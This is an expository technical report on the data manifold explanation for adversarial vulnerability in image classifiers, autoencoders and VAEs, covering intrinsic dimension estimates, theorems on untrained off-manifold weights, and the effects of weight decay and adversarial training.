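# The data manifold argument for adversarial vulnerability in learned encoders and decoders

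## The argument and the terms it uses

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that an attacker chooses by optimization to make the model fail. In the best-known case, a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise label correctly. Encoders and decoders, which are also learned functions, can fail in a similar way. An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image.

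The data manifold argument is a common explanation for adversarial vulnerability. On this account, real data lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs, and training determines the model's behavior only on that surface. Nearly every direction leads off the surface, so a short step may be enough to reach inputs on which the model behaves badly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) called this "a widely accepted theory", which had displaced earlier explanations based on rare pockets in a classifier's decision surface and on the linearity of deep networks. They also noted findings that cast doubt on it.

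### How many dimensions an image has

The ambient dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates that record each input. It is 784 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels; 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs; and 150,528 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, at the usual resolution. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a standard test set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Each picture has 4,096 pixel values, but the pictures differ only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one number), so the intrinsic dimension should be 3. The data manifold is the surface of that lower dimension near which the data lie.

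According to the manifold hypothesis, most high-dimensional data of practical interest have such a surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the support for it. Some of the support is everyday observation. Random pixels practically never form a natural image, while a natural image can always change slightly and remain one. Other support is theoretical. The number of samples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the dimension, which would make learning infeasible in 3,072 dimensions. For data on a manifold, the growth depends on the intrinsic dimension instead. Models do learn from realistic amounts of data, which suggests some structure of this kind, though other kinds of structure could also make learning easier. The direct evidence comes from measurement.

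The simplest measurement uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions, or components, along which a data set varies most, then counts how many of them account for a given share of the variance. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 86 components account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 98 do so in CIFAR-10, about 11% and 3% of the ambient dimensions. For 95% of the variance, the counts rise to 153 and 216.

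PCA measures the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the data, which can exceed the data's intrinsic dimension because a curved surface needs a larger flat space to hold it. The chapter *Autoencoders* of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) illustrates this by sliding one MNIST digit vertically. The amount of shift is enough to describe every image in the series, so the series has intrinsic dimension 1. Yet the pixels brighten and darken as the strokes pass over them, so the images trace a curved path through 784 dimensions. An adversarial perturbation built only from the leading principal components can therefore still leave the data manifold, since a random mixture of components rarely looks like a digit, and a perturbation in the discarded components may be part of the data's ordinary variation.

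Nearest-neighbour methods cope better with curvature. On a surface of dimension d, the number of data points within distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so d can be estimated from the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, one standard estimate of d is the inverse of the average of log(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used k between 3 and 20 in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* and obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. They also checked the method on images from a generator network with 128 inputs, holding all but ten at zero, and the estimates settled near ten.

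The exact values are unreliable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate about 20 dimensions for a single CIFAR-10 class, and warned that such figures are lower bounds unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d. They got about 10 with a linear measure, the participation ratio, which is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. A few strong components dominate this ratio. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* lists results from eight methods for the MNIST digit 1. Six of them fall between 7.9 and 13, but one is 84.7. On the sculpted face, all eight exceed 3, and the highest is 25.7. The argument needs only the order of magnitude, which holds despite this disagreement. Whether the digit 1 has 8 dimensions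 or 85, roughly 700 or more of the 784 dimensions remain.

A single smooth surface is also a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that image classes form separate pieces with different intrinsic dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) treats this "union of manifolds" as a generalization of the classic hypothesis. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow for data that only concentrate around a manifold, as real photographs do because sensor noise spreads them a little in every direction.

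### Directions along the manifold and away from it

A d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space has d independent tangent directions at each point, along which one can move a very small distance and stay on the manifold. The remaining D − d directions, at right angles to these, are the normal directions. An on-manifold perturbation, such as thickening a pen stroke or tilting a digit, keeps an image on the data manifold. An off-manifold perturbation moves the image away from the manifold and typically looks like faint noise.

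*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) centres its account on the codimension, D − d, because a larger codimension gives more directions in which to build a perturbation off the manifold. On average, a random direction has a fraction d/D of its squared length in the tangent directions. That fraction is under 1% for CIFAR-10 if d is 26, and about 0.03% for ImageNet if d is 43.

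A change in a normal direction ought to be harmless, because it moves the input further from all real examples and, as Melamed and colleagues point out, no closer to those of another class. If the model's answer changes anyway, the cause is the model, not any real ambiguity in the image.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which maps an input x to a code z = f(x), and a decoder g, which maps the code to a reconstruction g(z). The code is also called the latent representation. Training minimizes a reconstruction loss, such as the squared distance ‖x − g(f(x))‖² averaged over the training set. The code usually has far fewer coordinates than the input, so the model cannot simply copy the input to the output.

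Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, in which the code is random. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code. A sampling step then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z. The loss has two parts. One is the reconstruction error. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed distribution called the prior, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and equals

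½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

summed over the coordinates of the code. This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the term pulls the codes of all inputs toward the same region and discourages very small σ. Both parts of the loss are averages over the training inputs, and neither contains a term for any other input.

### Budget and gain

Any model fails if the input changes enough, so a claim about adversarial perturbations needs a perturbation budget, which is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The budget must specify the norm because the same change can have a different size in each. For example, a common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel value by that amount produces a change of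 L2 length 1.74.

Gain is the size of the change in a function's output divided by the size of the change in its input. For very small changes, the Jacobian, the matrix of the function's partial derivatives, determines the gain in every direction, and its largest singular value is the worst-case local gain. If an encoder has a worst-case local gain of 50, some perturbation of length 0.01 moves the code by about 0.5, provided the gain stays that high over the whole step. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gain between any two inputs. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) linked surprising adversarial examples to representations with a large Lipschitz constant.

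The gain of μ only partly determines how vulnerable a VAE is, because the code is noisy. A shift of 0.5 in the mean is large if σ is 0.05 and negligible if σ is 5. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) therefore derives a bound that contains both the encoder's Jacobian and its variance.

### The argument as five premises

With these terms the argument reads as follows.

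1. The data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below the ambient dimension.
2. Training constrains the model only on that manifold.
3. Almost all directions lead off the manifold.
4. The model is therefore free to change sharply within a small distance of the data.
5. An attacker can find such a change within the perturbation budget.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the clearest statement for classifiers. To resist every perturbation of size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data manifold. This tube has the full ambient dimension even though the manifold has low dimension. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong at many points very close to it. *Autoencoders* states more cautiously that some learning algorithms behave correctly on the manifold but "may have unusual behavior" off it.

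The second premise is the least exact of the five. Training data are a finite set of points, not a surface, and Cemgil and colleagues center their diagnosis of VAEs on this, writing that outside the training points "we have no control over the encoder". *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* traces extreme errors in a VAE's codes to the same gap in its objective. But this gap includes the parts of the manifold between training images. Cemgil and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE does not necessarily map images from its own decoder back to the codes that produced them, even though those images are meant to resemble the data. A failure on such an image would be a failure to generalize, with no departure from the manifold. Training may also constrain the model in a thin layer around the manifold, because sensor noise and noise deliberately added during training both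 supply examples slightly off it.

The argument so far is the encoder version, in which the unfamiliar inputs are images off the data manifold. In the decoder version, they are codes that the encoder does not produce during training. The decoder never receives these codes in training, so training does not constrain its output for them.

The decoder version of the argument is weaker because a code space has few unused dimensions. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) uses an MNIST model with 20 code coordinates, and Pope and colleagues estimate that the data has 7 to 13 dimensions. That leaves perhaps ten unused directions, compared with several hundred in the input space. The sampling step in a VAE also surrounds each training code with a small cloud that extends in every direction, so the decoder is trained on codes that lie off any thin surface.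 The two versions can still combine, because an input off the data manifold can produce a code unlike any the decoder saw in training. *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis on VAEs, reports that inputs unlike the training data mostly receive codes in "holes", the empty regions of the code space.

### Freedom off the manifold is not yet high gain

The argument can fail at the step from the fourth premise to the fifth, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis, at points (x₁, 0). Let the encoder be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + a·x₂ and the decoder g(z) = (z, 0). Every data point has x₂ = 0, so the reconstruction is perfect for any value of a. The worst-case local gain of the encoder is √(1 + a²). With a = 0, the gain is 1, and a small step off the axis doesn't change the code. With a = 100, the gain is about 100, and a step of 0.01 off the axis moves the code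 as far as a step of 1 along it. Since the data don't determine a, its value depends on other factors, such as the initial weights, the architecture, a penalty on large weights, or noise in training.

The manifold picture can also support the opposite prediction, that the gain a in the normal directions should be small. According to *Autoencoders*, the constraints that prevent an autoencoder from copying its input generally favour solutions that are less sensitive to the input. Only variation along the manifold helps reconstruction, so the encoder becomes insensitive to changes orthogonal to it. For two-layer classifiers on flat data, however, Melamed and colleagues proved that standard training leaves large gradients in those directions. The gain therefore depends on the model and the training, and has to be established case by case.

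Stutz and colleagues prove in an appendix that if a classifier's loss is constant along the manifold, the gradient of the loss has no tangent component, so an attacker who follows the gradient must leave the manifold. The proof is sound, but it does not close the gap described above, because it gives only the direction of the gradient and not its size, which could be zero. The result also does not apply to an encoder's code, which has to change along the manifold if the decoder is to tell different images apart.

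A high gain at one point is not enough evidence for the fifth premise either. Melamed and colleagues caution that a large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial perturbation, since the function may level off before the output has changed much. The evidence has to be a change in the output at the full perturbation budget.

Finding that adversarial perturbations leave the manifold is weak evidence that the manifold causes the vulnerability, because over 99% of the squared length of a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is also off the manifold. Better evidence would be a higher gain in normal directions than in tangent directions for steps of equal length, or a model that recovers when the normal part of the perturbation is removed.

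### When an attack on an autoencoder succeeds

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but an autoencoder has no label, so an attack on one is judged by the reconstruction. Tabacof and colleagues distinguish two outcomes an attacker might want. In an untargeted attack, a slightly altered image produces a badly damaged reconstruction. In a targeted attack, the reconstruction is a completely different but valid image chosen by the attacker, such as a 7 when the input still looks like a 2. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, likewise describe VAEs as "fooled into reconstructing a chosen target image".

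Either aim can work through the code or through the output. A latent-space attack moves the code toward the code of a target image, or as far as possible from its original position. An output-space attack optimizes the reconstruction directly. The targeted latent-space attack of Tabacof and colleagues looks for the distortion δ that minimizes

Δ(f(x + δ), f(t)) + C‖δ‖,

where t is the target image and C sets the price of distortion, and it keeps all pixels within their valid range. For an ordinary autoencoder Δ is the distance between the two codes, and for a VAE it is the KL divergence between the two code distributions. Since success is a matter of degree, they vary C and record how close the reconstruction comes to the target at each level of distortion. They express that distortion as a fraction of the distance between the original and the target, because at a fraction of 1 the attacker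 could simply hand over the target image.

An attack can succeed on the code without succeeding on the output, because a code can move a long way in a direction that barely affects the decoder. The units of the code are also arbitrary. Multiplying every code by ten and rescaling the decoder's input to match raises the encoder's gain tenfold but leaves every reconstruction the same. A change in the code is therefore meaningful only relative to the usual distance between the codes of different images or, in a VAE, relative to σ. For the output, the natural reference is a gain of 1, which an autoencoder would have if it faithfully copied the perturbation into its reconstruction. Only a gain well above 1 shows that the model has amplified the change.

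### What different models can test

No single model puts all five premises to the test. Each of the following bears on a different part of the argument.

| Case | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Data on a flat subspace | The first premise holds by construction, so the question is whether ordinary training turns freedom off the manifold (premise 4) into a change an attacker can use (premise 5) |
| Image classifiers | Whether the perturbations that attackers find really leave the manifold, and whether failures also occur on it |
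| Variational autoencoders | The encoder version: whether a small change to the image moves the code or the reconstruction sharply (premises 4 and 5) |
| Denoising autoencoders | What happens when training includes inputs off the manifold, so that premise 2 no longer holds as stated |
| Autoencoders that protect a classifier | Whether moving an input back toward the manifold removes the failure, even against an attacker who knows the defence |
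| The image encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Whether premises 4 and 5 hold for a large encoder in practical use |
| Learned decoders | The decoder version: whether small changes to a code produce large changes in the output |
| Autoencoders that read language-model activations | Whether premise 1 carries over to data that are not images, and whether the rest of the argument follows |

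## Data on a flat subspace, where the argument can be proved

The simplest data manifold is a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. For such data, one can follow a small network's weights through training and work out what happens in the directions in which the data do not vary. Melamed and colleagues used this approach to prove that two-layer classifiers keep large gradients in those directions and that a small perturbation there is enough to change the label. Their proof supports, for flat data, the dimpled manifold model that Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

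### Weights that training never changes

The network has D inputs, a hidden layer of m neurons and one output, whose sign is the predicted label:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x), summed over i = 1, …, m.

Neuron i takes the inner product of the input x with its weight vector wᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. The neuron is active on x when the inner product is positive. Before training, every coordinate of wᵢ is drawn at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/D, a standard choice, and each uᵢ is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent then trains only the wᵢ. The data lie on a subspace of dimension d, which leaves ℓ = D − d directions orthogonal to it.

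For a training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a scalar multiple of x. Each training step therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to wᵢ, and any such combination lies in the subspace. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value, no matter how long training lasts or how many examples there are.

The product of these leftover weights with any input in the subspace is zero, so they have no effect on the output until an input leaves the subspace. In this setting, the second premise of the manifold argument, that training constrains the model only on the manifold, is exactly true.

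### How large the leftover gradient is

At a data point x₀, the gradient of N with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. Let k be the number of active neurons. The orthogonal part of the gradient is then a sum of k independent random vectors, each with ℓ coordinates of variance 1/(mD), so its squared length is close to kℓ/(mD). The theorem leaves room for bad luck with a factor of two. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the orthogonal part of the gradient has length at least

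√(kℓ / 2mD).

Melamed and colleagues write d for the ambient dimension, so in their notation the bound is √(kℓ/2md).

The bound depends on the fraction of neurons that are active, k/m, and the fraction of directions that are orthogonal to the data, ℓ/D. Suppose D is 784, as in MNIST, the data fill 32 dimensions, and half the neurons are active. The bound is then 0.49, and the typical value is 0.69. A larger codimension would barely change either number, because ℓ/D is already 0.96 and cannot exceed 1.

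A gradient of 0.69 is dangerous only because the output is small compared with the input. If the input coordinates have a size of about 1, the input has length √784 = 28. The output does not need to be that large, because the classifier trains on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))) for a label y of 1 or −1. This loss is almost flat once N(x) has the correct sign and a moderate size, so training nearly stops there. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the margin, the smallest correct output on the training set, stays below the order of log²D. For very large D this is far less than √D, but at D = 784 it is 44, which is more than 28, so the estimate does not show that the output is small at the scale of MNIST. Actual margins can be much smaller. In their demonstrations, Melamed and colleagues stopped training at a margin of 0.3 or 0.1. With an output of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.69, a perturbation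 of length 0.43, or 1.5% of the length of the input, would bring the output to zero if the gradient stayed constant along the way.

### From a gradient to a changed label

Since the gradient may not stay constant, the paper also proves directly that a perturbation exists. Its direction combines the leftover weights of all the neurons. For a point with a positive output, one adds the leftover weights of the neurons with negative uᵢ and subtracts those of the neurons with positive uᵢ. A step in this direction raises the input to every neuron that lowers the output, and reduces the input to every neuron that raises it. Let k′ be the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to the prediction. The label changes for some perturbation no longer than

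8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ).

Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every data point, and only the length depends on x₀. One pattern of noise can therefore make the classifier mislabel many inputs.

The theorem requires the codimension ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which is far larger than the number of neurons, m. In the MNIST-sized example this permits a hidden layer of only three neurons, and at ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions it permits about 200. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their technique. The constants in the bound are also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and opposed to the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's length is 46 times the output. For an output of 0.3, that allows a perturbation half as long as the input. The theorem establishes that the perturbation exists and how it scales with dimension, but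 realistic perturbation sizes have to come from experiments.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should remove it. Melamed and colleagues show that if the initial weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√D, the orthogonal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. Choosing β = 1/(D√2) brings the gradient below 1/√D, so changing an output of ordinary size takes a perturbation about as long as the input.

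L2 regularization, also known as weight decay, has the same effect during training. It adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. With step size η, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and no term from the data counteracts the shrinkage. After T steps, they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values in one of the paper's demonstrations, reaching the paper's guarantee in the 784-dimensional example would take about 37,000 steps.

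An experiment with a three-layer network supports this explanation. The data were either points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, or MNIST images projected onto their 32 leading principal components. The initial first-layer weights were divided by increasing factors before training, and the trained network was attacked at 200 points. With smaller initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to the orthogonal directions needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that the leftover weights cause the vulnerability, because shrinking the initial weights changed it mainly in the directions where the theory places the leftover weights.

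Weight decay does not help every network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments with vision transformers, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The results suggest that stronger weight decay can increase vulnerability by compressing the network's internal features into fewer dimensions, where they interfere with one another.

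Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Training can change a weight vector in any direction that the whole data set spans, and because of curvature and sensor noise, photographs span nearly every direction. Training on real images may therefore leave the weights unchanged in few directions, apart from those of pixels that are black in every training image. But many directions have very little variance, and the weights there receive small gradients and change slowly. A similar effect is therefore plausible for real images, but the theorem does not prove it.

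### Whether the effect survives long training

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability disappears if training runs to convergence. When training on the logistic loss continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit. Under certain conditions, their overall direction converges to one in which each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Because those inputs lie in the subspace, the weight vectors have no component orthogonal to it.

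The two results are compatible. The leftover weights keep their initial size while the other weights and the output grow, so the perturbation needed to overturn the output also grows. In practice this growth is slow, because the loss is nearly flat by then. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights still matter in any finite training run, but they don't consider them the main cause.

They propose another mechanism that does not depend on the initial weights. In their model, the data form clusters, and every point in a cluster has the same label. The clusters lie on parallel copies of one d-dimensional subspace, each with its own small random shift in the D-dimensional space. Because all points in a cluster share a shift, the shift helps predict the label, and the network learns to use it. An attacker can subtract the shifts that go with the correct label and add those that go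 with the other label.

For this model, Haldar and colleagues bound the size of perturbation that is enough to change the label. In the L2 norm, the bound for off-manifold perturbations falls as the gap D − d grows, then levels off at a value that depends on d. On-manifold perturbations of comparable or slightly smaller length also change the label. In the L∞ norm, the off-manifold bound falls to zero as the gap grows. Much of this drop comes from the choice of norm, since a change of fixed L2 length can spread over more coordinates.

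This mechanism supports the manifold argument less than it may seem to, because the original argument concerned directions about which the data contain no information. Here, the network is sensitive off the subspace because it learned something there, and the attack moves the input toward the other class's shifts.

The experiments still show that extra dimensions can make a network more vulnerable. Haldar and colleagues added a border of grey pixels to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension without changing the distance between any two images. A border three pixels wide raises it from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) became easier to attack in the L2 norm, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a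 side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, going from 29 to 31 by one method, but the networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose. This result is harder to interpret because the attacks had an L∞ budget, which allows a change five times as large in the L2 norm at 320 pixels as at 64.

In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. The apparent contradiction with the experiment of Melamed and colleagues comes from a difference in the data. When data lie exactly on one subspace, there are no shifts to learn, so the leftover weights are the only source of sensitivity off it. When clusters have shifts, removing the leftover weights does not remove the learned sensitivity.

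### Why training around the manifold is costly

An obvious remedy is to train on inputs slightly off the manifold. Adversarial training does this by adding worst-case perturbations to the training examples. If it succeeds completely, the classifier is correct within a ball of radius ε around each example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how much of the tube of radius ε around the manifold these balls cover. For n examples on a manifold with d-dimensional volume V, the covered fraction is at most of the order of

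n · (2π/ℓ)^(d/2) · ε^d / V.

For a fixed training set, this goes to zero as the codimension ℓ grows. On a flat manifold, a point at height h above the manifold and sideways distance s from the nearest example is inside that example's ball only if h² + s² ≤ ε². When ℓ is large, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where h is almost ε, so a point there is inside the ball only if s is close to zero.

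One of their test sets consists of two parallel square planes, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both planes. The same balls fill at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10 and at most 0.7% at codimension 500, by the exact form of their bound. The number of balls needed to cover the whole tube grows at least as fast as ℓ^(d/2), but the number needed to cover the planes does not depend on ℓ.

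Adversarially trained networks became easier to attack on this data as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped, but the networks still did worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the original 450. That classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors at any codimension tested. An input that moves away from one plane at right angles stays closest to that plane until it is halfway to the other. The training points were therefore enough to determine the correct label throughout the tube. Whether a model is unconstrained off the manifold depends on the learning method as well as the data.

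A sequel, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), replaced the ball around each example with its Voronoi cell, the region closer to that example than to any other. These cells extend far in the normal directions. At codimension 500, the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes rose from 0.87 to 0.92. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.4, accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 2.6% for a model given standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, both methods had an average accuracy of 0.29.

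The earlier paper also measured the direction of successful attacks on data from two concentric circles. In a two-dimensional space, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of the normal direction, compared with an expected 11% of random perturbations. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but over 99.9% of random perturbations would be that close, so only the two-dimensional result is evidence that the attacks tend towards the normal direction.

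### The same reasoning for a linear autoencoder

The following calculation is this report's own and extends the reasoning about leftover weights to an autoencoder with a linear encoder f(x) = Ax and a linear decoder g(z) = Bz. The data again fill a d-dimensional subspace, and the code also has d coordinates.

Training minimizes the sum of ‖x − BAx‖² over the training inputs. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give the gradient with respect to the encoder as

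2Bᵀ(BA − I)XXᵀ,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. If a vector n is orthogonal to every input, then Xᵀn = 0, and no training step changes An. The encoder's response to n keeps its random initial value, as in the classifier.

By contrast, any part of the decoder's output that lies off the subspace adds to the reconstruction error on the training data, so training removes it. The trained decoder therefore maps every code to a point on the subspace.

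Suppose an attacker adds n to a data point x. The code changes from Ax to Ax + An, and the reconstruction changes from x to x + BAn, which is still on the subspace. If ℓ is at least d, the attacker can almost certainly use the leftover weights to move the reconstruction to any point on the subspace by choosing n. An off-manifold input can therefore produce a plausible but wrong reconstruction, even an exact copy of a different data point, although the part of the input that lies in the subspace is still x.

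The closest published result is a theorem in *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) about a one-layer linear network, with no code in the middle, trained to copy a single image. The network correctly reproduces the part of a new input that is parallel to the training image and multiplies the rest by its random initial weights. The result looks like white noise. The autoencoder's decoder converts the same kind of random response into something that resembles data.

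### What the attack costs

Suppose the ambient space has 1,000 dimensions, the data and the code each have 50, and the encoder's initial weights have variance 1/1000. Suppose also that the trained encoder preserves lengths on the data. The decoder must then preserve lengths too, or the reconstruction would have the wrong length.

The leftover part of the encoder is a random matrix with 50 rows and 950 columns. By a standard estimate, its singular values lie between √0.95 − √0.05 = 0.75 and √0.95 + √0.05 = 1.20. These are the gains in the 50 orthogonal directions that affect the code. The other 900 orthogonal directions have no effect, so a random off-manifold perturbation has a gain of only about 0.22.

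If the input coordinates have a size of about 1, each data point has length √1000 = 31.6, and two unrelated points are √2000 = 44.7 apart. Moving the reconstruction from one to the other requires a perturbation of length between 44.7/1.20 = 37 and 44.7/0.75 = 60, typically 47. Replacing the whole input with the target requires a perturbation of length 44.7. Combining on-manifold and off-manifold changes reduces the required length to between 29 and 36, still at least 64% of the distance between the two points. The first four premises of the argument hold here, in the sense that the data do not constrain the encoder off the subspace, yet no small perturbation produces a large failure.

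The classifier had a similar gain, about 0.69, but was vulnerable because a classifier's output only has to cross zero, and its margin stays small as inputs get longer. An autoencoder's output is as long as its input, so a large change in the reconstruction requires either a large perturbation or a gain well above 1.

The assumption about lengths matters because, if the encoder shrinks the data, the decoder has to enlarge the codes to compensate, and it enlarges the effect of the leftover weights by the same factor. This can happen under ordinary conditions. Gradient descent with very small steps and no regularization keeps AAᵀ − BᵀB constant, so a difference in scale between the two initial matrices persists through training. Suppose the decoder's initial weights have variance 1/50, set by the same rule as the encoder's (one divided by the number of inputs to the layer). The trained encoder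 then shrinks data to about 0.22 of their length, and the decoder enlarges codes about 4.5 times. The length of the change the attack typically needs falls from 47 to about 11, a quarter of the distance between the two points. The autoencoder now amplifies off-manifold changes, but by much less than an imperceptible attack would require.

### Removing the leftover weights

Weight decay also removes the leftover weights from the autoencoder. It adds λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. At any point where training converges, the encoder's gradient is zero. Multiplying that gradient by a vector n orthogonal to the data subspace removes the data term and leaves λAn = 0, so the encoder maps n to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove, more generally, that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every such point. They also show that weight decay shrinks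 the reconstruction. If σ² is the sum of the squared data coordinates along a principal direction, the best solution reconstructs that direction at 1 − λ/σ² of its true size, and loses it entirely if σ² is below λ.

Input noise has a similar effect. Suppose that training adds independent noise of variance s² to every input coordinate but still asks for the clean x as output. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one example is

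‖x − BAx‖² + s²‖BA‖².

The second term penalizes any response to a direction in which only the noise varies. Its gradient shrinks An toward zero if the decoder uses every coordinate of the code. The noise supplies training examples in directions where the data don't vary. Nonlinear denoising autoencoders train in the same way, but this proof doesn't cover them.

The architecture can remove most of the leftover weights without either measure. Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks of up to five layers learned to copy almost any image after training on a single digit. A convolutional filter sees many small patches of each image, and together these patches can vary in every possible direction even when the whole images do not. They proved that a one-layer network copies every image correctly if it trains on enough independent patches. Deep fully connected networks and 20-layer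 convolutional networks tended to return the training digit whatever the input, so they copied badly but were very insensitive to changes in the input.

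## Image classifiers and whether adversarial images leave the manifold

The theorem for flat data doesn't cover photographs or handwriting, so the evidence on image classifiers comes mostly from experiments. Researchers have tested whether adversarial perturbations move images off the data manifold and whether classifiers also fail on images that lie on it. Others have proposed explanations in which the manifold matters less.

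### Explanations that came first

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial images and thought that they sat in pockets of wrong labels so rare that ordinary test images would almost never hit them. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to linearity instead. A neuron computes an inner product w·x. If an attacker changes every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the product changes by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. If every weight has size 0.018, w has length 1, and changing each coordinate by 8/255 in this way shifts the product by 1.7. The same change with random signs typically shifts it by 0.03.

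Linearity is at best part of the explanation. In a truly linear network, an attack would need only one large step, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) came closest to the manifold argument. Where the data vary very little in some direction, the decision boundary can tilt in that direction and pass close to the data without reducing accuracy. The leftover weights in the flat-subspace theorem are the extreme case, where the data do not vary at all.

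### Tests on images with a known manifold

For most image data, nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the images with a program, so that the manifold is the set of images the program can produce.

Stutz and colleagues tested whether adversarial images leave the manifold using FONTS, a set of images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They shift, shear, scale and rotate each letter. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold has 6 dimensions within a 784-dimensional image space. They attacked classifiers with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then searched for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

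Random noise would give nearly the same result, since it would keep about 99.6% of its length once its on-manifold part is removed. The result on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, has the same limitation. Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space that its 50 nearest neighbours span, and the distance to the manifold again roughly equalled the length of the perturbation. Random noise would keep about 97% of its length after its part in that flat space is removed.

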